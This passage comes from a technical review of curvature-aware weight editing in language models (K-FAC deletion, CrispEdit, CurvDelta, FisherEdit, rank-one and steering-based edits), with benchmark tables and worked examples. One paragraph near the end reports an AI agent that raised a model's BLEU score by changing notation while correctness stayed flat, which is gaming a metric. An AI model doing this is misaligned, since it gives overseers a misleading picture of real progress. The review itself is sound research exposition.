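| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | 83% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% | 74% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% | 66% |
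| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 63% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 40% |

On TriviaQA, the edited model kept 95% of its accuracy when the prompt included the source text and 83% when it didn't. This suggests that the edit mainly damaged the model's memory for facts, not its ability to understand the questions.

Across a set of 26 relations, the deletion reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for company chief executives, one of the rarest. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern fits the idea that rarely needed facts depend on low-curvature directions.

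The gains in logic are less convincing than the losses. The improvement on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250. In the example Merullo and colleagues show, both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The unedited model then joins this to the last term with "or" and gets the wrong answer, while the edited model uses "and" and gets the right answer despite the earlier error.

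BalancedSubnet preserved facts and arithmetic much better than the K-FAC edit. The K-FAC edit did slightly better on average across the 27 tasks of BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, scoring 47.5% against 46.3%. The K-FAC edit looks like a poor choice for a product that has to answer factual questions without looking anything up, but it is more attractive for a model that always has documents to work from and a calculator.

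### Why arithmetic suffers

In one GSM8K problem about sheep in three cities, the unedited and edited models wrote the same steps, word for word, and found the same counts of 20, 80 and 160. The unedited model added these to get 260, but the edited model got 220. Goodfire concludes from this and similar cases that the lower mathematics scores come largely from calculation errors. Results on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fit this account, since accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

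One explanation is that the model has memorised many individual sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model with 7 billion parameters could easily store their sums, and a calculation like the one above could combine two stored results. The other explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the model has a precise but rarely used mechanism for calculation. Deleting part of this mechanism could change one digit and leave the rest of the answer intact. Merullo and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. The model may also use something between the two. Goodfire mentions earlier research that found features for adding particular ranges of numbers, which are neither single memorised sums nor a general method.

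The pattern of errors could help show whether the deletion removed separately stored sums or damaged a mechanism for addition. If the model stores sums separately, errors should be most common for sums that are rare in the training data, and failing at 47 + 38 should be weak evidence that the model will fail at 47 + 39. A damaged mechanism should instead produce systematic errors, such as a wrong tens digit across a range of numbers. The answer of 220 has only the tens digit wrong, but one example is consistent with both explanations.

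Arithmetic could also be so fragile that any edit of this size would harm it. BalancedSubnet provides some evidence against this, since it raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did but barely affected multi-step arithmetic. Object counting fell sharply after both edits, so that loss may have little to do with curvature. Merullo and colleagues don't report these benchmarks for SVD, an important gap because SVD suppressed recitation equally well at 7B. If SVD left arithmetic intact, the damage would be specific to low-curvature directions and perhaps avoidable. If SVD also harmed arithmetic, any deletion of this kind may have difficulty suppressing recitation without harming arithmetic.

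Goodfire calls the edit heavy-handed and suggests training useful abilities back in. Another option is to delete less by choosing the target more carefully.

### Removing chosen material

The deletion edit cannot remove one passage and leave another, because its ranking of components does not depend on any particular text. Two methods from 2026 are more selective, and each uses roughly half of the K-FAC statistics.

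Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use only the input side. Let A_t be the sum of aaᵀ over the inputs for the material to remove, and A_r the same sum for everything else. They calculate the part of W that serves the target as

W_t = W A_t (A_t + A_r)⁻¹

and subtract a multiple of it from W. If 90% of the squared activation along some input direction comes from the target, the full edit removes 90% of what W reads from that direction. If 1% does, it removes 1%. This is the inverse-curvature step of the previous section with V = WA_t and with G replaced by the identity, so it needs no gradients. It also means that the edit takes no account of how much each output direction affects the predictions.

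In an image classifier, removing the part of the weights for one class lowered accuracy on that class but not on the others. Kwon and colleagues also applied the method to language models with billions of parameters. The parts for different classes or topics are additive, so one can calculate each part once and then remove any combination. But the formula assumes that all of W came from training, as if the initial weights had been zero.

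*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) edits columns of the down projection, which determine what each neuron writes to the residual stream. For each passage, the method finds a few neurons that promote the next token and changes their columns. The change lowers each neuron's direct contribution to that token's score while altering its contributions to all other tokens' scores as little as possible. If U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and u is its column for the promoted token, the change is a multiple of (UUᵀ)⁻¹u. Here UUᵀ plays the role of G, under the simplifying assumptions that the layer affects the logits only directly and that every token's score matters equally.

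They tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces, using a stricter test than Merullo and colleagues did. They counted a passage as recovered if any of 21 outputs came close to it, including outputs from random sampling and from beam search, which explores several likely continuations at once. With at most five changes per passage, 24.5% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 32.0% for REVS, an earlier method that made about 75 times as many changes. For these figures, they restored the original weights after each passage, so the result does not show what happens when one model has to forget all 634. The same test would be worth running on the deletion edit, which has so far been tested only on the single most probable continuation.

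A third approach, like that of Ikram and colleagues, changes the weights within the low-curvature directions instead of deleting those directions. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses it to train the model to forget chosen material.

### Sycophancy and the other end of the spectrum

There seems to be no published test of K-FAC deletion on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, or on any similar trait. The nearest work uses singular values instead of curvature. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël studied eleven open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and, in ten of them, traced sycophancy to the largest singular directions of a single MLP matrix. SVD truncation, as Merullo and colleagues used it, keeps these directions, so it would probably not remove sycophancy.

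Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that shrinking the dominant direction lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 31 to 77 percentage points, while strengthening it raised the rate on neutral prompts by 18 points. The second result matters because damaging a model could also reduce sycophancy, but reversing a damaging edit would be less likely to increase it. The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour was spread across the spectrum. Strong edits also harmed other abilities, although a milder edit to one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

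As with truthfulness, it also matters how well the same edit works at other layers. A large singular value does not imply high curvature. In the two-by-two example, the singular direction of W with the larger singular value has an estimated curvature of 0.64, and the one with the smaller value has 2.38. To find out whether a deletion edit would keep or remove the directions Noël identified, one would have to compute G and A for the same matrices and measure the curvature along those directions.

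## Training an edit inside low-curvature directions

Merullo and colleagues deleted the components of the weights that lay in low-curvature directions. CrispEdit, a method by Ikram and colleagues, uses such directions to train new edits. The CrispEdit experiments on language models use K-FAC and mostly test factual edits.

### Projecting the gradient

CrispEdit starts from a constrained problem:

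minimise L_edit(θ) subject to D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε

L_edit is the loss on the edit examples, D measures how far the model's outputs on the reference data have moved from those of the original weights θ₀, and ε is a small tolerance. Adding D to the loss as a penalty would mean running the reference data through the model throughout training, which is expensive when there is far more of it than there are edits. CrispEdit instead approximates D by ½ΔᵀFΔ and forbids movement along the sharpest directions:

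1. Run the original model on the reference data and compute G, A and their eigenvectors for each matrix to edit.
2. Starting from the sharpest component, block components until they account for a share γ of the total curvature. Record this in a mask M, with 0 for blocked components and 1 for the rest.
3. Compute the gradient V of the edit loss on a batch of examples.
4. Rotate V into the curvature basis, apply the mask and rotate back: V_proj = U_G((U_GᵀVU_A) ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ.
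5. Update the weights with V_proj and return to step 3.

In the two-by-two example, with curvatures [[4, 1], [0.4, 0.1]] and γ = 0.9, the mask blocks the top row. Without the projection, an all-ones step raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 5.5 = 2.75. The projection changes the step to [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which lowers the estimated increase to ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. If all four weights affect the edit equally, the projection halves the benefit but cuts the loss increase to an eleventh.

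The inverse-curvature step divides each component of the gradient by its curvature, while the projection multiplies it by 1 or 0. For the same predicted divergence of 0.02, the projected step lowers the behaviour's loss by 0.57, compared with 0.34 for the plain gradient and 0.74 for the undamped inverse. The projection has a smaller predicted benefit than the undamped inverse, but it doesn't depend on the exact values of the smallest eigenvalues, which are the least reliable.

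The mask limits the direction of the edit but not its length. The algorithm does not use ε, so a long enough edit can exceed any tolerance.

### Why the model need not have converged

Ikram and colleagues remove the linear term that the reference loss has away from a minimum by measuring the change with a Bregman divergence. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the logits z, and z₀ are the original logits, then

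D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z − z₀)

Subtracting the last term makes both D and its gradient zero at the original weights. The part of D's Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits is also zero there, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian exactly at those weights, however long the model has trained.

With softmax and cross-entropy, the correct token contributes only a linear term to ℓ, which cancels in D. D is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, so it doesn't depend on the correct answers in the reference data and counts improvements as changes too. If there are two possible tokens and the correct one's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls by 0.18 but D rises by 0.02.

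### Editing in several rounds

Corrections often arrive over time, and later edits should not undo earlier ones. After each round, the sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, computes G and A on the new edits and averages them into the running statistics. The next mask then protects both the reference data and the earlier edits, without storing the earlier examples.

This worked well only when the statistics for the edits covered the whole sequence. When Ikram and colleagues left out the prompt tokens, as they do in the edit loss, 12% of edits worked, compared with 71.1% when they included them. The two runs also used different numbers of edits per round (500 and 100), so this isn't a clean comparison. They suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent.

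### Editors that use only the input statistics

Several earlier fact editors can be understood as using A without G. ROME, the rank-one editor mentioned earlier, takes the down projection's input for a fact, called the key k, and a desired change e in the output. It looks for the Δ that satisfies Δk = e while changing the outputs for reference inputs as little as possible on average. The solution is

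Δ = e(A⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀA⁻¹k)

Minimising the full K-FAC objective under the same constraint gives the same Δ, because G cancels. Statistics about the outputs can therefore help only in choosing the output change e. CrispEdit does not fix e beforehand, so its training can favour output changes that have little effect on predictions for the reference text.

MEMIT extends this approach to many facts at once. Put the new keys in the columns of K₁, the desired output changes in E and a sample of reference inputs in K₀. Least squares then gives

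Δ = EK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₀K₀ᵀ is A multiplied by the number of reference inputs. AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on K₀ with a projection that removes the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues.

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, AlphaEdit's ideal subspace lies inside CrispEdit's. If Δa = 0 for every reference input a, the layer's outputs and therefore the predictions stay the same, so the curvature along Δ is zero. The converse fails because Δ can change the layer's outputs in ways that the later layers don't carry through to the predictions.

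The proof concerns directions with exactly zero curvature or activation. In practice both methods use thresholds, so neither method's subspace may contain the other's. In the two-by-two example, an AlphaEdit-style projection that removes the stronger input would leave the right-hand column, with curvatures 1 and 0.1, while CrispEdit leaves the bottom row, with curvatures 0.4 and 0.1.

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's default projection has little effect. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions, and switching it off barely changed the results. The results depended much more on a separate penalty on the size of the update. A stricter projection protected unrelated facts better but made the edits less successful. AlphaEdit's problems in practice are therefore not simply due to its subspace being too small.

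The clearest evidence for including output information comes from the LeNet-5 experiment mentioned earlier. Ikram and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits to 99% accuracy, then trained it on images of clothing while projecting out directions that mattered for digits. They recomputed the projection whenever the weights had moved by more than 25%, whereas the batch version in the language-model experiments computes it only once. Across a wide range of thresholds, projections based on the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC all gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than one based on input statistics alone.

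### Three thousand facts in Llama-3-8B

For the main test, Ikram and colleagues edited the down projections in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using reference text from Wikipedia. They made 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers as intended after editing, and generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those questions. The model wrote its answers freely, and another language model graded them.

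They asked each question both on its own and inside a short question-and-answer template. The table shows the results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. IFEval measures instruction-following.

| Method | Reliability, template | Generalisation, template | Reliability, no template | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% | – |
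| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 4 min |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1% | 62.9% | 72.8% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 74.0% | 44 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5 min |
| LoRA | 9.1% | 7.4% | 18.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 47 min |

Each ability score comes from 200 questions per task, so the rise on GSM8K is within sampling error. The falls after AlphaEdit and fine-tuning are far too large to be due to chance. CrispEdit is fast partly because it reuses stored curvature statistics. The six minutes that Ikram and colleagues report for 3,000 edits does not include the time needed to compute those statistics.

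The fine-tuned model learned the facts better than these numbers suggest. When the test supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens at each step, the model's reliability was 99.1%, the same as CrispEdit's. When it wrote freely, it sometimes gave the right answer and then repeated it without stopping, as with "endangered species" for the status of a bird. The grading instructions count repeated answers as wrong, so some of CrispEdit's advantage comes from preserving the ability to end an answer.

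When the questions came without the template, CrispEdit did less well on the other two datasets: CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, and WikiBigEdit, which contains changes to real-world facts. The comparison includes UltraEdit, another fast editor, because it did well on WikiBigEdit.

| Dataset and method | Reliability, template | Reliability, no template | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
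| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 76.5% |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5% | 39.1% | 73.0% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 74.0% |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7% | 40.8% | 73.0% |
| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit | 59.2% | 55.4% | 74.5% |

AlphaEdit's better results without the template came with large losses on GSM8K. On WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit was almost twice as reliable as CrispEdit without the template and had no visible effect on GSM8K, so its advantage is harder to discount. Reliability without the template matters because a fact that the model gives only when the question has a particular format is of limited use in a chatbot.

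CrispEdit also affected neighbouring facts. On CounterFact questions about related subjects, whose answers should not change, its edits lowered the score from 89.4% to 55.2% in the test that supplies the earlier tokens. AlphaEdit scored 69.1% and fine-tuning 47.9%. A general sample of Wikipedia text evidently protects broad skills better than the facts closest to an edit, so adding text about related subjects to the reference data may help.

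### Sensitivity to the settings

Without projection, the ZsRE edits lowered GSM8K accuracy to 50.0%. Projecting with statistics from ten reference samples raised it only to 57.5%, but 50 samples were enough to restore it to 74.0%. With γ fixed at 0.9, reliability peaked at 78.4% with 500 samples and fell to 69.9% with 100,000.

Ikram and colleagues describe the method as robust to γ, which is true for ZsRE and WikiBigEdit. But on CounterFact, γ = 0.5 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 73.5% to 43.5%, while γ = 0.6 left it at 75.0%. At γ = 0.99, the model kept its general abilities, but reliability on ZsRE with the template was only 37.8%, because this value left too little room for the edits. The main comparison probably favours CrispEdit a little, because it uses γ = 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets, close to the best values in these tests, while the competing methods ran with their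 published settings.

CrispEdit performed well after 10,000 ZsRE edits, with a reliability of 77.4% with the template, but only 31.1% without it. AlphaEdit's reliability fell to 0.3% and its GSM8K score to zero.

The side effects were larger on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, GSM8K accuracy was unchanged, but the IFEval score dropped from 48.3% to 32.8%. The average over the five ability tests fell by almost 7 percentage points, so the headline claim of less than 1% average degradation does not hold for this model.

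### Keeping the whole update in the flat subspace

CrispEdit projects each gradient before passing it to Adam, an optimiser that rescales every weight's gradient separately. The rescaling can push the update back into sharp directions, as *CurvDelta* points out. Suppose the flat direction for two weights is (1, 2) and the sharp one is (2, −1). A projected gradient of (1, 2) lies entirely along the flat direction, but Adam's first step changes both weights by roughly the same amount, so it points along (1, 1). A tenth of that step's squared length lies along the sharp direction.

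CurvDelta instead trains an unrestricted matrix δ and applies its projection to the edited weights:

ΔW = P_G δ P_A

P_G and P_A remove the leading eigenvectors of G and A, so the weight change stays in the chosen subspace whatever the optimiser does. This subspace is smaller than CrispEdit's because a component must be flat on both the input and the output side. In the two-by-two example with γ = 0.8, CrispEdit can change the whole bottom row, while CurvDelta can change only the bottom-right weight. But CurvDelta stores only the leading eigenvectors, and it used less time and memory than CrispEdit, including the time to compute the statistics.

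The CurvDelta experiments compared training in low-curvature directions with training in equally large subspaces of high-curvature or random directions, a control missing from much of this literature. Low-curvature directions worked better for making Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget invented author profiles. At the highest learning rate, training in either of the other subspaces produced less forgetting and damaged the model more. This is good evidence that the curvature itself helps, beyond the effect of restricting the number of directions. CurvDelta also produced cleaner forgetting and preserved more of the model's usefulness than a version that projects the gradients onto the same subspace before each Adam step.

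The same experiments tested whether a model can learn a new skill when training changes its weights only along flat directions. The table shows results after training on 100,000 mathematics examples. "New skill" is average accuracy on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and "retained knowledge" is average accuracy on three general-knowledge tests. "Replay" is ordinary fine-tuning with some reference text mixed in.

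| Method | Gemma-3-1B, new skill | Gemma-3-1B, retained | Llama-2-7B, new skill | Llama-2-7B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.3% | 18.1% | 36.0% | 31.7% |
| Replay | 21.6% | 14.4% | 36.6% | 42.5% |
| CrispEdit | 19.0% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 36.9% |
| CurvDelta | 21.2% | 22.9% | 34.7% | 41.8% |

On Gemma, CurvDelta learned as much as fine-tuning and lost much less. On Llama, plain replay did slightly better than CurvDelta on both measures, so curvature methods are not always worth the added complexity when reference text is available during training.

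CrispEdit's limits were clearer in the forgetting tests. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was made to forget 10% of the invented authors, its utility score fell from 62.7 to 42.0 with CrispEdit and 38.9 with fine-tuning, but rose slightly to 63.2 with CurvDelta. These tests cover removing knowledge, not changing habits or values.

K-FAC also underestimated the side effects. It predicted a much smaller divergence than the measured one, although the two rose and fell together across learning rates and thresholds. Its predictions can be used to compare settings, but a tolerance ε calculated from them would not be a safe limit.

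### Safety and other behaviours

The February 2026 version of CrispEdit mentions safety only as future work. The ICML 2026 version adds safety unlearning, and Ikram and colleagues report in its abstract that capabilities fell by less than 1% on average across the editing benchmarks and safety tasks. This figure measures side effects, and the abstract gives no separate result for how much unsafe behaviour the edits removed. The published results are therefore much more detailed for edits to facts than for edits to behaviour.

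*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) is closer to a direct test of behaviour. Its method aims to restore safe responses in models that fine-tuning has made less safe. It uses influence functions and second-order optimisation to raise the loss on harmful outputs while preserving performance on the fine-tuning task. The paper reports fewer harmful responses in several model families, with equal or better usefulness.

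If a broad habit, such as agreeing with the user, depends on high-curvature directions, the mask would block the edit. Excluding conversations that show the habit from the reference data would allow the edit but also reduce the protection for other conversational skills. A possible compromise is to include conversations that cover the same topics but show the assistant already behaving as wanted.

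### Curvature as a penalty

A projection rules out some directions and treats the rest as equally safe. A penalty allows movement in every direction but discourages it in sharp ones, so an edit can still use a sharp direction if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

FisherEdit, the method of Yang and colleagues, adds such a penalty to the least-squares problem that MEMIT and AlphaEdit solve. It minimises

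‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits and Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal empirical Fisher value for one weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it once from 1,000 MMLU questions with their real answers, so it is a different statistic from K-FAC with sampled labels. Each row of Δ has its own exact solution, which needs no gradient steps.

The two-by-two example can supply the curvatures F, with λ = 1, no earlier edits, a key of (1, 1) and a desired change of 1 in both outputs. The edit then achieves 56% of the desired change in the first output, where the weights are sensitive, and 93% in the second, whereas ROME would make the full change in both.

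After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 99.9% on edit success, 90.9% on paraphrases and 75.7% on unrelated neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit scored 99.8%, 90.2% and 73.3%. FisherEdit's average was 1 to 2 points higher on all three models tested. With FisherEdit, perplexity on general text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. These scores are not comparable with those of Ikram and colleagues, who used different tests and three times as many edits.

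When Yang and colleagues replaced all the Fisher values with ones, edit success and paraphrase scores stayed about the same, but the score on neighbouring facts fell by around 3 points, to 72.2%. Random values made all three scores worse. Most of the method's success therefore comes from penalising large updates. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with CrispEdit.

A K-FAC penalty can also help when combining separately trained changes. In task arithmetic, researchers fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones to get a vector τ. Adding τ to the model gives it the task's behaviour, and subtracting τ should remove that behaviour. But applying one task's vector often disturbs the model's behaviour on another task.

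In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) propose TAK, which penalises this interference during fine-tuning. For the model's linear approximation around the original weights, the average squared change that τ causes in the other task's outputs is exactly τᵀCτ, where C is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a squared loss on that task's data. K-FAC approximates C with the factors G and A, which are small enough to store and can be shared without the data behind them. Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for adding and subtracting tasks, including on image models.

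With many tasks, TAK merges their statistics so that storage does not grow with the number of tasks. This loses information, because a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. Suppose one task has curvature 1 only in the top-left weight of a 2×2 weight matrix, and another only in the bottom-right. The true average is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], but averaging G and A separately gives 0.25 everywhere. Half of the penalty then falls on weights that neither task uses. CrispEdit-Seq has the same problem when it averages statistics over rounds of edits.

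### Why deletion harmed arithmetic and writing did not

Deleting flat components reduced OLMo-2's GSM8K accuracy from 67.5% to 44.7%. CrispEdit wrote thousands of facts into flat components of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the model's GSM8K accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 76.5%. One might expect both edits to damage arithmetic if it depends on flat directions.

One likely reason is the size of the change. Deletion removes a component's entire coefficient, while writing adds to it. Suppose arithmetic makes up a twentieth of the reference text, and one weight with a value of 3 has a curvature of 2 on arithmetic and zero on everything else. Its average curvature is only 0.1, so both methods would treat it as flat. Setting it to zero raises the loss on arithmetic by ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, but adding 0.2 to it raises that loss by only 0.04. A large enough edit to this weight would do the same damage as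 deletion.

Another difference is that CrispEdit's gradients come from prompts about facts, so before projection its weight changes respond only to input directions that occur in those prompts. These changes might hardly affect arithmetic, even if both rely on low-curvature directions. Deletion removes every component below its threshold, including those used only for arithmetic.

However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison. Merullo and colleagues changed the gate and up projections in layers 23 to 25, while Ikram and colleagues changed the down projections in layers 19 to 23 of a different model. They also used different reference data and evaluation procedures. Arithmetic may depend less on the matrices that CrispEdit edited.

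Unprojected fine-tuning on CounterFact lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 18.0%, so edits that use sharp directions can harm performance on this test. The drop may not reflect damaged arithmetic, because the same model's IFEval score fell to 22.7%, and a model that cannot follow the answer format or stop writing will fail word problems even if it can still add. The maths training in *CurvDelta* shows that changes in flat directions can improve performance on word problems, but not that the original model's arithmetic was stored there.

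A fair test would compare three changes of equal size to the same matrices in one model: deleting flat components, adding random values to them, and training new facts into them. Simple sums would be a better measure than word problems because they depend less on instruction-following. If all three changes did similar damage, the size of the edit would explain the difference between the published results. If deletion did much more damage, that would suggest that arithmetic depends on information in the existing coefficients.

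## Turning an activation direction into a weight edit

CrispEdit and related methods learn an edit from examples of the desired outputs. For many behaviours, researchers already have something simpler, an activation direction v. They usually find v by averaging the model's activations over text that shows the behaviour and subtracting the average over text that doesn't. Activation steering applies v while the model runs. Researchers can also build v into the weights of any matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as an MLP layer's down projection or an attention layer's output projection.

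### Removing a direction from a matrix's output

Let v have length one, and let o = Wx be the matrix's output. Steering can remove a fraction λ of the output's component along v by replacing o with o − λ(v·o)v. (Here λ is a strength, not an eigenvalue.) Since v·o = vᵀWx, the weight change

ΔW = −λv(vᵀW)

has the same effect for every input. It is a rank-one edit that writes along v and reads from Wᵀv, the input direction that makes W write along v.

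Take W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] from the deletion example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Then vᵀW = (2, 3), and the edited matrix is

W_new = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]]

which never writes along v, because 0.6 times its first row plus 0.8 times its second row is zero.

This edit matches steering at the output of one matrix. It does not remove v from the residual stream, because other layers still add components along v. Removing v from the stream requires editing the token embedding, every attention output projection and every down projection, all with λ = 1. The edited model then computes exactly what the original would if extra code removed v after the embedding and after every layer. Bias terms break this match unless they are edited too, and an extra normalisation step between a layer's output and the residual stream can also break it.

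When λ is below 1, the weight edit and the activation edit have different effects. The weight edit shrinks each layer's contribution along v once, when the layer writes it to the residual stream. An activation edit that halves the stream's component along v after every layer also halves the contributions from earlier layers again, and a contribution halved ten times is about a thousandth of its original size.

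The other common kind of steering adds a fixed vector αs to the stream. Adding a bias of αs at the layer's output reproduces this. A change to W alone generally cannot, since ΔWx depends on x. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares learned steering vectors to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only bias terms. It notes that the gradients in training differ because BitFit's bias enters before the layer's output joins the stream.

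### Rank-one edits as conditional steering

A rank-one change uwᵀ to a weight matrix adds (w·x)u to the output, which is steering along u with a strength that depends on the input x. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA this way, with one of its two thin matrices measuring how far the input points along certain directions and the other holding the directions to steer along. Trained adapters can be even simpler. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that LoRA adapters added on 40 tokens, half from training examples and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all of them lay along a single line.

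In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do the reverse and turn weight changes into steering vectors. They multiply a weight change by a strength s, differentiate a layer's activations with respect to s, and average the result over many inputs. For a change uwᵀ to one matrix, the steering vector at that matrix's output is (w·x̄)u, where x is the matrix's input and x̄ is its average. Averaging discards the variation in w·x from token to token. Their error bound grows with this kind of variation and with how nonlinearly the activations respond to s. They report that their vectors control both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

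The lost variation does not always matter. On image and video generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared fixed steering vectors to LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters and found no detectable advantage for the adapters. For a language model, a condition seems more useful when the behaviour should change in only some conversations.

The effect of editing a neuron's column in a down projection depends on the neuron's activation. The layer's output is the sum of hⱼdⱼ over its neurons, where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j and dⱼ is its column of W_down. Changing the column to dⱼ + c adds hⱼc to the residual stream, which steers along c when hⱼ is positive and does nothing when hⱼ is zero. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, describe such edits as "a conditionally activated steering vector". In a SwiGLU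 layer, hⱼ can also be negative, because the up projection's output can have either sign, and the edit then steers away from c. Anyone choosing c should first check the sign of hⱼ on the relevant text.

Koltcov and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which a language model analysed the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model prone to getting stuck in loops while reasoning. The language model changed 64 columns in each of two of Qwen's down projections, about 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The experiment didn't compare this edit with random edits of the same size, so it isn't clear how much the choice of direction mattered.

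In one experiment, an AI agent made sparse edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to raise its BLEU score, a measure of textual overlap with reference answers, on differential equations. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on second-order equations, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same. The edited model had only adopted the notation of the reference answers. The edit successfully changed the model's style, but someone who saw only the score might have mistaken this for an improvement in mathematics.

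### Where to write the correction

The edit −λv(vᵀW) is one of many that remove the same amount. For any vector b, let

ΔW = b(vᵀW)

Then vᵀ(W + ΔW) = (1 + vᵀb)vᵀW. If vᵀb = −λ, a fraction 1 − λ of the component along v remains. This condition fixes one of b's d degrees of freedom, and the other d − 1 determine what the edit adds orthogonal to v. The plain edit, b = −λv, adds nothing there.

The component that an intervention writes at right angles to v can greatly affect the model's behaviour. *The Halt Vector* (2026) tried to train a steering vector for shorter reasoning into a model's weights. Training only for a large component along the vector made the model worse. In the most extreme version, the model wrote 43% more text, its accuracy fell to 57%, and it stopped producing the marker that ends its reasoning. Training the layer to reproduce the whole steered activation worked, because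 this target also specified everything at right angles to the vector. A method that uses the free part of b therefore needs a way to limit the damage.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, choose b to disturb the model's predictions as little as possible. Their rule follows from the statistics already introduced. On one token, the edit changes the output by (v·o)b. If g is the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to o, the average change in the output distribution is about

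½E[(v·o)²(g·b)²]

Suppose that the two squares are uncorrelated, as K-FAC assumes. The average then splits into E[(v·o)²], which does not depend on b, and bᵀGb. It remains to minimise bᵀGb subject to vᵀb = −λ. With a Lagrange multiplier, the condition for a minimum is that Gb is proportional to v, so

b = −λG⁻¹v / (vᵀG⁻¹v)

Here A cancels and G determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, whereas in ROME G cancels and A determines which inputs trigger the edit.

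Chen and colleagues don't use the full G. They keep its diagonal, Fᵢ, which is the average squared gradient for output coordinate i, with tokens sampled from the model. Theirs is therefore a diagonal Fisher estimate and not K-FAC. They also add a small constant, or ridge, to every entry:

F̃ᵢ = Fᵢ + ρF̄

bᵢ = −λ(vᵢ/F̃ᵢ) / Σⱼ(vⱼ²/F̃ⱼ)

F̄ is the average of the Fᵢ, and ρ = 0.05. The ridge acts as damping, so a coordinate with almost no measured sensitivity gets at most 21 times the correction of one with average sensitivity and the same vᵢ. If all the Fᵢ are equal, the formula reduces to the plain edit.

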